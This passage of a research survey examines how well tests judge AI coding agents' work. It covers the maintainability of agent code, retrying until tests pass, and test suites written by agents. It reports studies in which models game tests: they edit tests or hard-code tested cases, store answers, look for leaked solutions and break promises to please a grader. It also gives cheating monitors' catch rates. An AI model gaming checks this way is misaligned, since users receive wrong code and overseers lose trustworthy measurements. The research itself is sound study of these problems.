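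The models also had one attempt at each task and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. The researchers think better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and they do not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and current models may do much better. The result mainly shows that test scores were a poor guide to how much of a model's work a project would accept.

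Reviewers are more cautious still when they know that AI wrote a change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey that asked developers how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated checks. For every type of change, more respondents rated the AI version below the human one than above it. The difference was smallest for added tests (81 lower, 39 higher) and largest for refactoring (146 lower, 21 higher). Refactoring reorganises code to improve its structure without changing what it does. Passing tests can show at best that nothing broke, not whether the new structure is better. Prejudice against AI may partly explain the survey answers, but it cannot explain the refusals in the blind review.

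Merging a change doesn't prove that it is good either. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the AI-written refactoring changes it examined. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from the code checker pylint, though they often removed old ones too.

### Building on an agent's code

Reviewers can only predict what later changes will cost. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tried to measure it with a method called CodeThread, which turns an ordinary benchmark task into two successive ones:

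1. The researchers delete the contents of certain functions in the original project, leaving only their names and inputs. A model then rewrites the functions from a description.
2. They keep the result only if it passes every pass-to-pass test and still fails the fail-to-pass tests. The agent's code then does what the human code did, as far as the tests can tell, and the original issue is still open.
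3. The same model tries to fix that issue twice, once starting from the agent's code and once from the human code. The benchmark's usual tests grade both attempts.

Any consistent difference between the two attempts should come from the code the model started with. The table shows how many points the success rate changed when the model built on agent code instead of human code. It covers only tasks where all four models' rewritten functions met the conditions in step 2.

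| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, rose in three and stayed the same in one. The results for Multilingual and FeatBench are weak evidence because a single task is worth 3.1 points on the first and 6.2 on the second. GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points comes from two tasks, while GLM 4.7's drop of 13.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro comes from 34 and deserves more weight. On the two larger benchmarks, success was lower with agent code in seven of eight comparisons, though GPT-5 showed almost no effect.

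Each model ran only once from each starting point, so some of the differences must be due to chance, which should favour both starting points equally. Across all runs, there were 454 cases in which a model succeeded from one version of the code and failed from the other. In 64.3% of them, the model succeeded from the human version.

Memorization could account for part of this. The human version is the real project's code, and the fix for it is public. A model that has partly memorized the fix can apply it more easily to the human code than to its own rewritten functions. The experiment can't separate this advantage from a real difference in maintainability.

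Patel and colleagues looked for features of the code that predicted which version led to success. None of the standard measures they tried on the code the model started from explained the difference. These included cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent routes through a function), cognitive complexity (which is higher for deeply nested code) and length. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its input or handles errors. When it had, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92).

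In the shop example, suppose the original discount function stops with an error when a product has no price, while the agent's version treats a missing price as zero. Every existing test supplies a price, so both versions pass. Later the owner asks for a page that catches the error and prompts the clerk to enter a price. The agent's code never raises the error, so the prompt never appears and the product goes on sale for nothing. Code like this can seem hard to maintain partly because it behaves wrongly on an untested input, and the fault does no visible damage until someone builds on the code.

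Differences between the agent's functions and the human ones explain only some of the failures. A language model attributed about 21% of the failures examined to these differences and classified 74% as unrelated. The statistical model as a whole also explains little of the variation. Agents tended to have more trouble with their own code in this experiment, but the reasons are mostly unknown.

### Many changes in a row

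CodeThread stops after one follow-up task, while *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents extend their own programs several times. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent sees only the new instructions and the code it has already written, and hidden tests check the result. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add two more programming languages, searches by code structure, automatic corrections, and then three further languages. An agent that builds the first version entirely around Python will have a lot to rewrite.

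None of the 15 models completed a single problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages, or 28.1% if the tests carried over from earlier stages don't count. The researchers also tracked two properties of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. For each function, they calculate

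mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

and then divide the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10 by the total. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 16, and ten functions of 16 lines with complexity 2. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160, and the small ones have 2 × 4 = 8 each, or 80 together. Erosion is 160/240, about 67%. If the next feature goes into the large function too, the figure rises.

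Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It wrote a near-identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options instead of moving the repeated code into a shared function. The average cost of a stage rose 2.2-fold from the first to the last, but later stages may have been harder, and a larger program takes longer to read whoever wrote it. The experiment had no human-written versions of the same programs for comparison.

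Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the projects, and verbosity averaged 0.44 for the agents and 0.19 for the projects. Human code also deteriorated, with erosion rising in 53% of the projects. Erosion grew about five times as fast in the agents' code, but that figure compares growth per stage, which adds a whole feature, with growth per human commit, which may change only a few lines. The verbosity comparison is also biased against the agents, because the researchers based the wasteful patterns partly on agent-written code.

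A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid improved the code at the start. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. In most cases the code still got worse from stage to stage, though GPT-5.4's improved. Tidier code did not make the later stages easier. With the prompt, GPT-5.5 passed all the tests at 9.2% of the stages, down from 14.8% without it, while GPT-5.3 Codex stayed at 11.2%. Like the CodeThread results, this suggests that the usual measures of complexity do little to predict how well an agent can build on a program, though they may still matter to a person who has to read it.

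### People and real projects

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) points out that benchmarks of this kind don't show how agents' code behaves in an active project after somebody has accepted it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 projects that had similar histories but had not adopted it. Most of the 806 adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and the researchers identified them by the settings files that Cursor users leave in a codebase. They measured how much each group changed over the same months, so that a trend affecting all open-source projects would cancel out.

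In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain had disappeared by the third month. Code complexity and warnings from automatic code checkers also rose, and those increases lasted. After adoption, complexity averaged 42% higher than expected and warnings 30% higher.

Much of the increase appears to have come from Cursor users adding code faster. When He and colleagues accounted for each codebase's growth in a second statistical model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects.

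Technical debt probably explains only part of why the gain in speed then disappeared. In the second model, doubling a project's complexity is estimated to reduce the lines added the next month by about 65%. By the same estimate, complexity would have to grow about threefold to cancel out the benefit of Cursor, but it grew by only 42% among adopters. He and colleagues think it likely that many developers tried the tool, became frustrated and stopped using it. Projects still showed a gain in speed in months when developers were adjusting their Cursor settings. Lines added are also a poor measure of progress, since writing a wordy program counts as faster work than writing a concise one that does the same thing.

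Cursor was not assigned to projects at random, so the projects that adopted it may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed. The tools date from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Companies that require reviews may also catch problems that volunteer projects let through.

Borg and colleagues avoided the selection problem with a randomised experiment. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application, 39 of them with an AI assistant and 37 without. In the second, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. All the solutions had passed the acceptance tests for the feature, so the experiment comes close to testing whether passing code written with AI is harder for people to change.

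One study found no sign that code written with AI was harder for other developers to maintain. Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for those who inherited code written without AI. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56), and its 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code. On a scale from 1 to 10, the quality of the finished code averaged 8.49 for the first group and 8.44 for the second. Developers who inherited the AI-assisted code more often made complicated functions worse, but they less often introduced functions that pass around long lists of simple values.

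With 75 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. Two thirds of the developers assigned to the second phase never submitted a valid solution, and the completion times exclude anyone who gave up because the code was too confusing. The assistants date from late 2024, when a developer normally directed the work and could tidy up the result. No participant in the first phase handed the whole task to an autonomous agent.

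The field study and the experiment don't really conflict. In the experiment, Borg and colleagues had people extend one small feature, and found AI-assisted code about as easy to change as other code. The field study by He and colleagues measured entire projects, where the main effect was more code. If each function is as easy to change as before but there are twice as many, maintenance can still take more work. Neither study is much of a guide to code that an agent writes alone.

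### If AI does the maintaining

These problems might matter less if people rarely read the code again. Conventions about short functions and clear names exist because programmers have limited time and memory. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds, and it can search the code of the shop's website for all six copies of the discount formula whenever the rule changes. If agents also make the next change, a reviewer who objects to wordy code may be asking for readability that no person needs.

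*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* by Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provides the best test of this argument. They built 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third tasks in each sequence twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code the agent itself had left. With five agent systems and two models, this gave 1,996 pairs of attempts. An attempt counted as a success if the agent solved the new task and the tests for all earlier tasks also passed.

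| State of the agent's own code before the new task | Pairs | Success from the developers' code | Success from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at least one earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Across all pairs, agents did 14 points worse on their own code than on the developers', but the whole loss came from cases where the agents' code was already failing earlier tests. Where it passed those tests, agents did at least as well on it as on the developers' code. The difference was 2.7 points in favour of the agents' code (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1), after excluding tasks that the agent had already solved by accident or that the researchers could not check. When an agent succeeded from both starting points, it used about the same amount of computation from each.

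Part of the loss in the first row comes from the scoring, which counts an old failure against the new attempt unless the agent repairs it. But the old failures also hindered the new work, and agents solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often when they started from their own failing code. The tests were hidden, so an agent couldn't know it had left something broken. A team that keeps the tests for earlier features and runs them after every change would catch many of these failures before building on them.

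This seems to contradict CodeThread, where agents did worse on agent code that had passed the tests. The studies used different models, and Pan and colleagues used small projects, with a median of about 1,700 lines of Python, so an agent could read most of the code before changing it. CodeThread's larger drops came from SWE-Bench Pro, where changes span more files. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. If only the new task counts, Pan and colleagues' interval runs from 3.8 points worse on the agent's code to 1.6 points better. CodeThread's average drop for bug fixes was about 4 points, just outside that range.

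Code that passed all the earlier tests sometimes still caused failures in later tasks. In one of the sequences, an agent had to make a Python 2 scheduling library work under Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developer defined a replacement once for the whole file. The agent changed only the lines that the task exercised, which left the general problem in place, and its version passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, the file contained newer code from the project's history that also used `xrange`. The developer's definition covered this code, but 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version, with an error unrelated to the task. The comparison is a little harsh, because a team that had merged the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing name when it wrote the newer code.

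Pan and colleagues conclude that teams should protect the earlier tests and need not review agents' code for style. This is reasonable advice for a small project that only agents will ever change, and it fits the finding that tidier code did not help the agents in SlopCodeBench. But it depends on the tests covering the behaviour that later work will rely on, and the missing price in the shop and the `xrange` case show that they do not always cover it.

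The argument is weaker wherever a person still has to understand the code. He and colleagues expect readability to matter until teams stop reviewing code altogether. A reviewer who wants to know whether the shop's archive importer could write outside its upload folder must follow every path through the code, which takes longer in a 240-line function than in a short one. Code that is harder to read therefore takes longer to verify, even if no person ever changes it.

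## What happens when models are trained and selected on passing tests

A team with no time to read an agent's code can tell the agent to try again until the tests pass. AI companies also train the next model on the attempts that passed. The test suite then determines which patches people keep and which habits a model picks up, in addition to grading finished patches. A suite that works well on ordinary submissions can become much less reliable when people use it this way.

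### Retrying until something passes

Suppose an agent gets 90% of its attempts at easy tasks right and 10% of its attempts at hard ones. Every correct patch passes the test suite, and so do 20% of the wrong ones. If the agent makes one attempt at each of 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, the easy tasks give 45 correct patches, which all pass, and 5 wrong ones, of which 1 passes. The hard tasks give 5 correct patches, which all pass, and 45 wrong ones, of which 9 pass. In total, 60 patches pass, and 10 of them (17%) are wrong.

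If the agent retries each task until a patch passes, it keeps only that patch and discards the failed attempts. On each attempt at an easy task, the chance of a correct patch that passes is 0.9 and the chance of a wrong patch that passes is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the final patch is wrong with probability 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. For a hard task, the two chances are 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the final patch is wrong with probability 0.18/0.28, or about 64%. (This applies the earlier formula for confidence after a pass to each kind of task separately.) Every task ends in a pass, but about 1 easy task and 32 hard tasks have a wrong patch.

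| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a passing patch (of 100) | Correct | Wrong | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| 2 | 74 | 57 | 17 | 22% |
| 5 | 90 | 63 | 27 | 30% |
| No limit | 100 | 67 | 33 | 33% |

The tests are as strict as before, and a pass on a hard task is as likely to be wrong on the first attempt as on the fiftieth. But easy tasks pass almost at once, so nearly all later passes come from hard ones. Of the 40 passes that retrying adds, about 23 are wrong.

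Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real models. They had models write many solutions to short Python tasks, used each task's ordinary tests to pick a solution, and graded the picks with a much larger set of tests. The share of wrong picks rose with the number of attempts, steeply for some models and slowly for others. Most tasks were indeed either easy or hard for a given model.

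Retrying also has a limit. In the example, no number of attempts gets more than 67 tasks right, so an agent that is right 70% of the time on its first try would do better without tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that many weaker models, even with unlimited attempts, could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. If one wrong solution did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best maximum number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computation. When the harm was large enough relative to the benefit, it was best not to try at all.

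The models date from 2024 or earlier, and their attempts were independent. An agent that reads the failure messages may do better if it finds the real fault, or worse if it fits its code to the tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models had more wrong solutions among their passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models' wrong outputs pass a fixed check more often. Both can be true, as the earlier figures for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 illustrate. The paper recommends measuring a check's error rate again whenever the model changes.

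### Programs that fit the visible tests

A search that keeps the highest-scoring program can discard a better one. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents had a full description and a visible test suite in which each test used one feature. A hidden suite tested the same features in combination, as the description said real users would use them. An automatic search procedure repeatedly prompted the agents to improve their programs, guided by the visible score.

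One task was to write a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions. In one run, an agent produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another candidate in the same run contained only stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it.

Such blatant cases were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped results could not use columns from the part that joined tables. Almost all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones, depending on the search procedure. The largest gaps grew by about 27 points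 for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches did not reliably close the gaps.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. That seems too broad, since some agents may have been unable to make the features work together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. An experiment in SpecBench supports this. When the researchers added combined-feature tests to the visible suite, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's grew by 25 points. Whatever the cause of the gap, a team that saw only the visible score would have been misled.

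### What a training reward reinforces

When selection is part of training, its effects stay in the model. In a simplified version of a common method, the model makes eight attempts at a task, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. An attempt's *advantage* is its score minus the average score of the eight. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

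Suppose that of eight attempts, two are correct, two are wrong but pass, and four fail. The average reward is 0.5, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.5, and training reinforces the wrong ones as much as the correct ones. On a harder task, there might be no correct attempts and one wrong attempt that passes. The average is then 1/8, so the wrong attempt has an advantage of 7/8 and is the only one that training reinforces.

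Training on test results doesn't directly reward or penalize anything the tests don't check. A safe version of the shop's archive importer and one that lets an attacker overwrite the website both score 1 if they pass the tests. The model can still learn to favour unsafe versions if they pass slightly more often, for instance because a safety check breaks a functional test.

A gap in a test suite lets the same wrong program through every time. Random grading errors would do less harm, because they favour different attempts each time and tend to average out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites work in which training tolerated random errors in up to 15% of the grades, and work on arithmetic in which consistent false passes sometimes made training collapse.

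### How often models exploit the tests

Both code with an honest mistake and code written to get around the tests can pass a weak test suite. To count only the second kind, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used tasks that no honest solution could pass. It took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions. Some tests had one wrong expected value, and others required two incompatible results. Under the instructions, the model had to give the description priority over the tests, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and report any test that was wrong. Any pass therefore meant that the model had broken the instructions.

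GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained one wrong value and 54% of those whose tests required incompatible results, but only 2.9% of the short problems with one wrong value. The models mostly cheated by altering the tests or writing code that treated the tested cases differently from all others. On short problems with incompatible tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. Allowing the models several submissions instead of one, which gave them more feedback, raised the average cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks with incompatible tests from 33% to 38%.

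These models are more than a year old, but newer ones still do it. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), nearly every model tested tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. The study did not include OpenAI's models. Measured rates of cheating can be too low. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) leaves a task's solution or its tests where an agent could find them and records whether the agent opens them, so it misses any other kind of cheating.

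Cheating can make a benchmark result almost meaningless. The testing organisation METR (2026) measures a task's length by how long a person would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a sound measurement.

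The figure for ordinary work is much lower, though it covers more than test gaming. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of OpenAI employees' real coding tasks. That includes actions such as uploading private data. But benchmarks of cheating use tasks that tempt models to cheat, so their rates don't measure how often everyday patches involve cheating.

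### Whether training teaches models to aim at the grader

Models could have picked up these habits from human writing or from training that rewarded them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison of two related models on tasks that could be exploited. DeepSeek-V3 exploited them 0.6% of the time, and a version with further reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. The survey calls the result suggestive because it covers one family of models and one set of tasks.

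*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model aims to do what the user asked or to get a high score. Both aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the user asked for, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The more closely the copies' behaviour follows what their documents say the grader rewards, the more the original model was seeking reward.

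They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish the task only by breaking a promise it had made to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
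| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any of the documents, so the large change came from the belief that the grader wanted honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or leadership in harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks.

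Training a model to cheat on tests strengthened its tendency to shift towards the grader's wishes. The average shift was 33 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version trained to cheat. Højmark and colleagues also cite a November 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking in production training, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, as evidence that a model that learns to cheat can start to misbehave in situations unlike those it trained on.

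The o3 results come from a single training run, and from versions without the safety training that a released model gets. They do show that training can make a model more responsive to what it predicts the grader will reward, as well as teaching it to write code that passes. With such a model, good behaviour on everything the tests cover is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### Whether the remaining defects become hidden

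More worryingly, training a model to pass tests might make its defects systematically hard to find. In the mild version, already described for better models, the model mainly stops making the mistakes that tests catch, so tests miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes but not a larger number. In the strong version, training increases the number of defects that tests miss, because work with those defects earns reward.

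Zhang directly tested the strong version on a small scale by training two copies of a small language model on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred generated tests per task. Zhang repeated this five times, then graded both kinds of model with generated tests on 292 new tasks.

The copies trained on the weak tests collected about 8 points more reward, but on the new tasks they did only 0.2 points worse than the others (90% interval from 0.4 points better to 0.7 worse). A total of 2,821 rewarded attempts passed the weak tests but failed the generated ones. On closer inspection, about half of these programs were wrong, and most of the rest had failed because of faults or arbitrary conventions in the generated tests.

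The mechanism described above was clearly present. In about 12% of the groups where any attempt passed the weak tests, every attempt that did so failed the stronger, generated tests, so any reinforcement went entirely to those programs. Yet such passes did not become more common during training, even when Zhang doubled its length. The models were already making the same mistakes before training. Experiments with two other model families gave similar results.

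This is evidence against the strong version, but only for models far smaller than commercial ones, on tasks that take a few lines of code. Models that small may be unable to find a clever way around a test. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports a less reassuring result on longer tasks. An agent trained on an unfiltered collection of tasks, some of which rewarded leaked answers or incomplete work, did worse on average than the paper's main model. But the collection also contained tasks that rejected correct work, so the false passes may not be the cause.

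The strong version remains a conjecture. Large models exploit tests, and at least one became more attentive to its grader during training, but none of these studies shows that training shifts a large model's ordinary bugs towards the ones that tests miss. Testing this would require repeating Zhang's comparison with a large model and grading both copies with a third test suite, unlike either of the two used in training.

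### Tests that the agent writes itself

Most real requests come without a hidden test suite, so the agent often writes the tests too. Those tests can preserve a bug in the code, like the assertion with an expected price of minus 40 dollars, or repeat the agent's misreading of the request. If the shop owner asks for free delivery "from 50 dollars" and the agent takes this to mean more than 50, the code will wrongly charge for delivery on an order of exactly 50 dollars, and the tests will pass because they contain the same mistake.

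In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much an agent's own code affects its tests. They collected faulty programs from five models and had the same models write tests, either in the conversation where the faulty code had appeared or in a new one with only the task description. Tests written after the code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the description alone.

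Neither the number of tests nor coverage, which was above 95% in both cases, explains the difference. Models that saw both the description and the code did barely better than models that saw only the code, so they seem to have relied mainly on the code. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not remove the gap. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote tests for buggy programs, and 3.8% of the tests confirmed the bug while 3.0% exposed it.

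Konstantinou and colleagues used mostly small models and deliberately kept faults that are hard to find, so 14% and 25% are not everyday detection rates. But comparing the two suggests that Anthropic's advice to write tests and code in separate sessions works best if the session writing the tests can't see the code. A fresh session can still misread "from 50 dollars" in the same way. Hamidi and colleagues found that model-written suites caught at most about 30% of the hard faults in their study, even with explicit specifications and inputs that trigger the fault.

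An agent's tests may still improve its work. *REAgent* (2026) found that only 13% of tests from a simple method were correct, meaning that they reproduced the bug and passed once the reference patch was applied. A more careful method raised this to between 23% and 46%, and its tests improved the agent's patches even though most were still incorrect.

The benefit is not always visible, though. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, which rarely writes test files, to write them for SWE-bench Verified tasks. It solved 359 of the 500 tasks with and without the request. Kimi K2 Thinking, which nearly always writes test files, solved 317 tasks normally. When told not to write them, it solved 304 and read about half as much text. That drop could be chance, but the data are also consistent with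 a real loss of up to 6 points. The test files contained more commands that print a value than assertions that check one. The agents used them largely to see what the program did, so a large number of test files is weak evidence that the agent has checked its work thoroughly.

### Hidden tests and richer rewards

The simplest defence against test gaming is to hide the tests from the agent. In ImpossibleBench, this cut cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the normal tasks because they had lost useful feedback. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them kept most of the benefit of that feedback, but stopped only the cheating that relied on editing. ImpossibleBench also gave models the option to stop and ask for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate on the tasks with incompatible results fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Users can easily give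 an agent the same option.

Hidden tests help less with training because, although an agent can't write code to fit a test it can't see, a wrong patch that happens to pass still gets the full reward. Some developers therefore add other checks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training process that grades each patch in a separate environment, removes traces of the original solution, and uses another model to check every passing patch for cheating. If that model flags a patch, the reward drops to zero.

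A judge like this also misses some cheating. In ImpossibleBench, model-based monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Cheating that the judge misses still gets full reward, so training could in principle favour the kinds it tends to miss.

Developers can also repair the tests before training begins. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, feeds deliberately wrong answers to an automatic checker to see which it accepts. Zhang had an untrained model attempt each task 16 times and counted how many of its passing solutions failed the stronger tests. These counts were a good guide to where false rewards would later occur (a rank correlation of 0.80). Zhang's method takes little compute, but it needs a stronger test suite for comparison, and a developer who has one could use it as the reward instead.

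### Training on security tests

A reward can cover security only if someone writes security tests for thousands of tasks. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to write them. The agent works from past security fixes, so it has both the vulnerable program and the repaired one. It states an effect that must never occur, lists different ways an attacker might cause it, and writes tests that try each one. The system keeps a suite only if at least one test fails on the vulnerable program and passes on the repaired one.

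A developer might test the shop's archive importer by requiring a particular error message when a file name points outside the upload folder. A test in AuraForge's style would check only that no file appears outside the folder, so an importer that renames or skips the file would also pass.

The researchers compared these tests with ones written by the projects' developers, using 2,450 agent-written programs that already passed their functional tests:

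| Security tests | Vulnerable programs rejected | Secure programs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Written by developers | 98.3% | 16.7% |
| Written by AuraForge | 98.6% | 2.8% |

Most of the correct solutions that the developers' tests rejected failed because the tests required some detail of the original fix. On 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, the developers' tests rejected every secure solution, so a model trained on them would have got no reward for solving the problem properly. AuraForge's tests rejected every secure solution on 4 tasks.

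The detection rates are probably too high. Wang and colleagues assumed a verdict was correct when both suites agreed on it, which happened for 93% of the programs, so a program with a flaw that both suites missed counted as secure. The method also depends on a known vulnerability and its fix, which nobody has for a new feature.

To see whether the tests were useful for training, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to imitate attempts by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that passed both kinds of test. This is simpler than reinforcement learning, but the tests still determined which attempts the model learned from. The results below combine the 186 tasks in SUSVIBES with 82 new ones in JavaScript and TypeScript.

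| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Working solutions (of 268) | Working and secure | Share of working solutions that were secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34 | 4 | 12% |
| Trained on attempts chosen with developers' tests | 68 | 14 | 21% |
| Trained on attempts chosen with AuraForge's tests | 82 | 18 | 22% |

Both sets of tests helped, and AuraForge's led to four additional secure solutions. That small difference may have arisen because AuraForge could supply tests for about twice as many tasks, not because its tests were better. AuraForge's clearest advantage is that it can produce training material for tasks where developers never wrote a security test. Nearly four in five of the trained model's working solutions still failed the security tests.

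## How far stronger tests and formal proofs close the gap

Most of the faults described so far got past example tests, in which somebody picks an input and writes down the right answer. Stronger methods cover more inputs for each rule a person writes, and a formal proof covers every input the rule allows. With any of these methods, somebody still has to decide what the rule should be.

### More example tests

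The simplest remedy is to write more tests of the same kind. Language models make this easy, and the strengthened test suites from Yu and colleagues rejected one in five patches that had passed the original tests. To avoid rejecting correct patches, their system also writes correct alternatives to the reference patch and loosens any new test that rejects one of them.

Adding tests to a fixed set of patches can only reduce the number that pass. Wu and colleagues, in their November 2026 audit of 33 studies, stress that the newly rejected patches may be wrong or may only differ from what the test's author expected. One benchmark in the audit, SWEPatchTest, measured how often generated tests accepted wrong patches and rejected correct ones across 619 tasks. With the best configuration, the tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference patch in 59% of tasks, but they judged every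 sampled patch correctly in only 9%. The second standard is demanding because a task fails it if even one patch is misjudged. In another study, researchers used generated tests to filter AI-written fixes. About 48% of the fixes they kept were correct by the benchmark's own tests, but the filter rejected four fifths of the correct ones.

A repair tool that searches thousands of candidate patches has to run the tests on each, so a larger suite leaves time for fewer candidates. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, larger suites led to fewer wrong patches, but under a fixed computing budget they could also lead to fewer correct ones. In another, a check for crashes and memory errors rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches, yet the repair tool that used it fixed only one more bug correctly. Today's agents make far fewer and better attempts than these older tools, so the loss of correct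 patches may be smaller now.

Since added tests can mislead in several ways, Wu and colleagues propose recording five kinds of information about the evidence behind each verdict. Take the shop's delivery rule, which the agent misread as free delivery above 50 dollars instead of from 50 dollars:

| Dimension | What to record | The delivery patch |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote the tests, when, and what the agent saw of them or their results | The agent wrote them after the code and reran them until they passed |
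| Behavioural scope | Which inputs and behaviours the tests cover | Orders of 20, 50 and 80 dollars |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected answers come from, and whether the code shares that source | The agent's own reading of the request, for both |
| Execution integrity | Whether the tests really ran, in what environment, with what errors or skips | All three ran normally |
| Label adjudication | Who compared the results with the requirement, and what remains in dispute | Nobody has asked the owner |

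The five dimensions do not add up to a score, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Testing a thousand more orders would widen the scope here but leave the mistake in place, since the expected answers would still come from the agent's misreading. A test counts as exposed even if the agent learns only whether its work passed, because the agent can use repeated results to guide its search without seeing the test's code. The profile is still a proposal. Wu and colleagues have not measured whether two people would fill it in the same way or whether it saves reviewers work.

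### Property-based and differential testing

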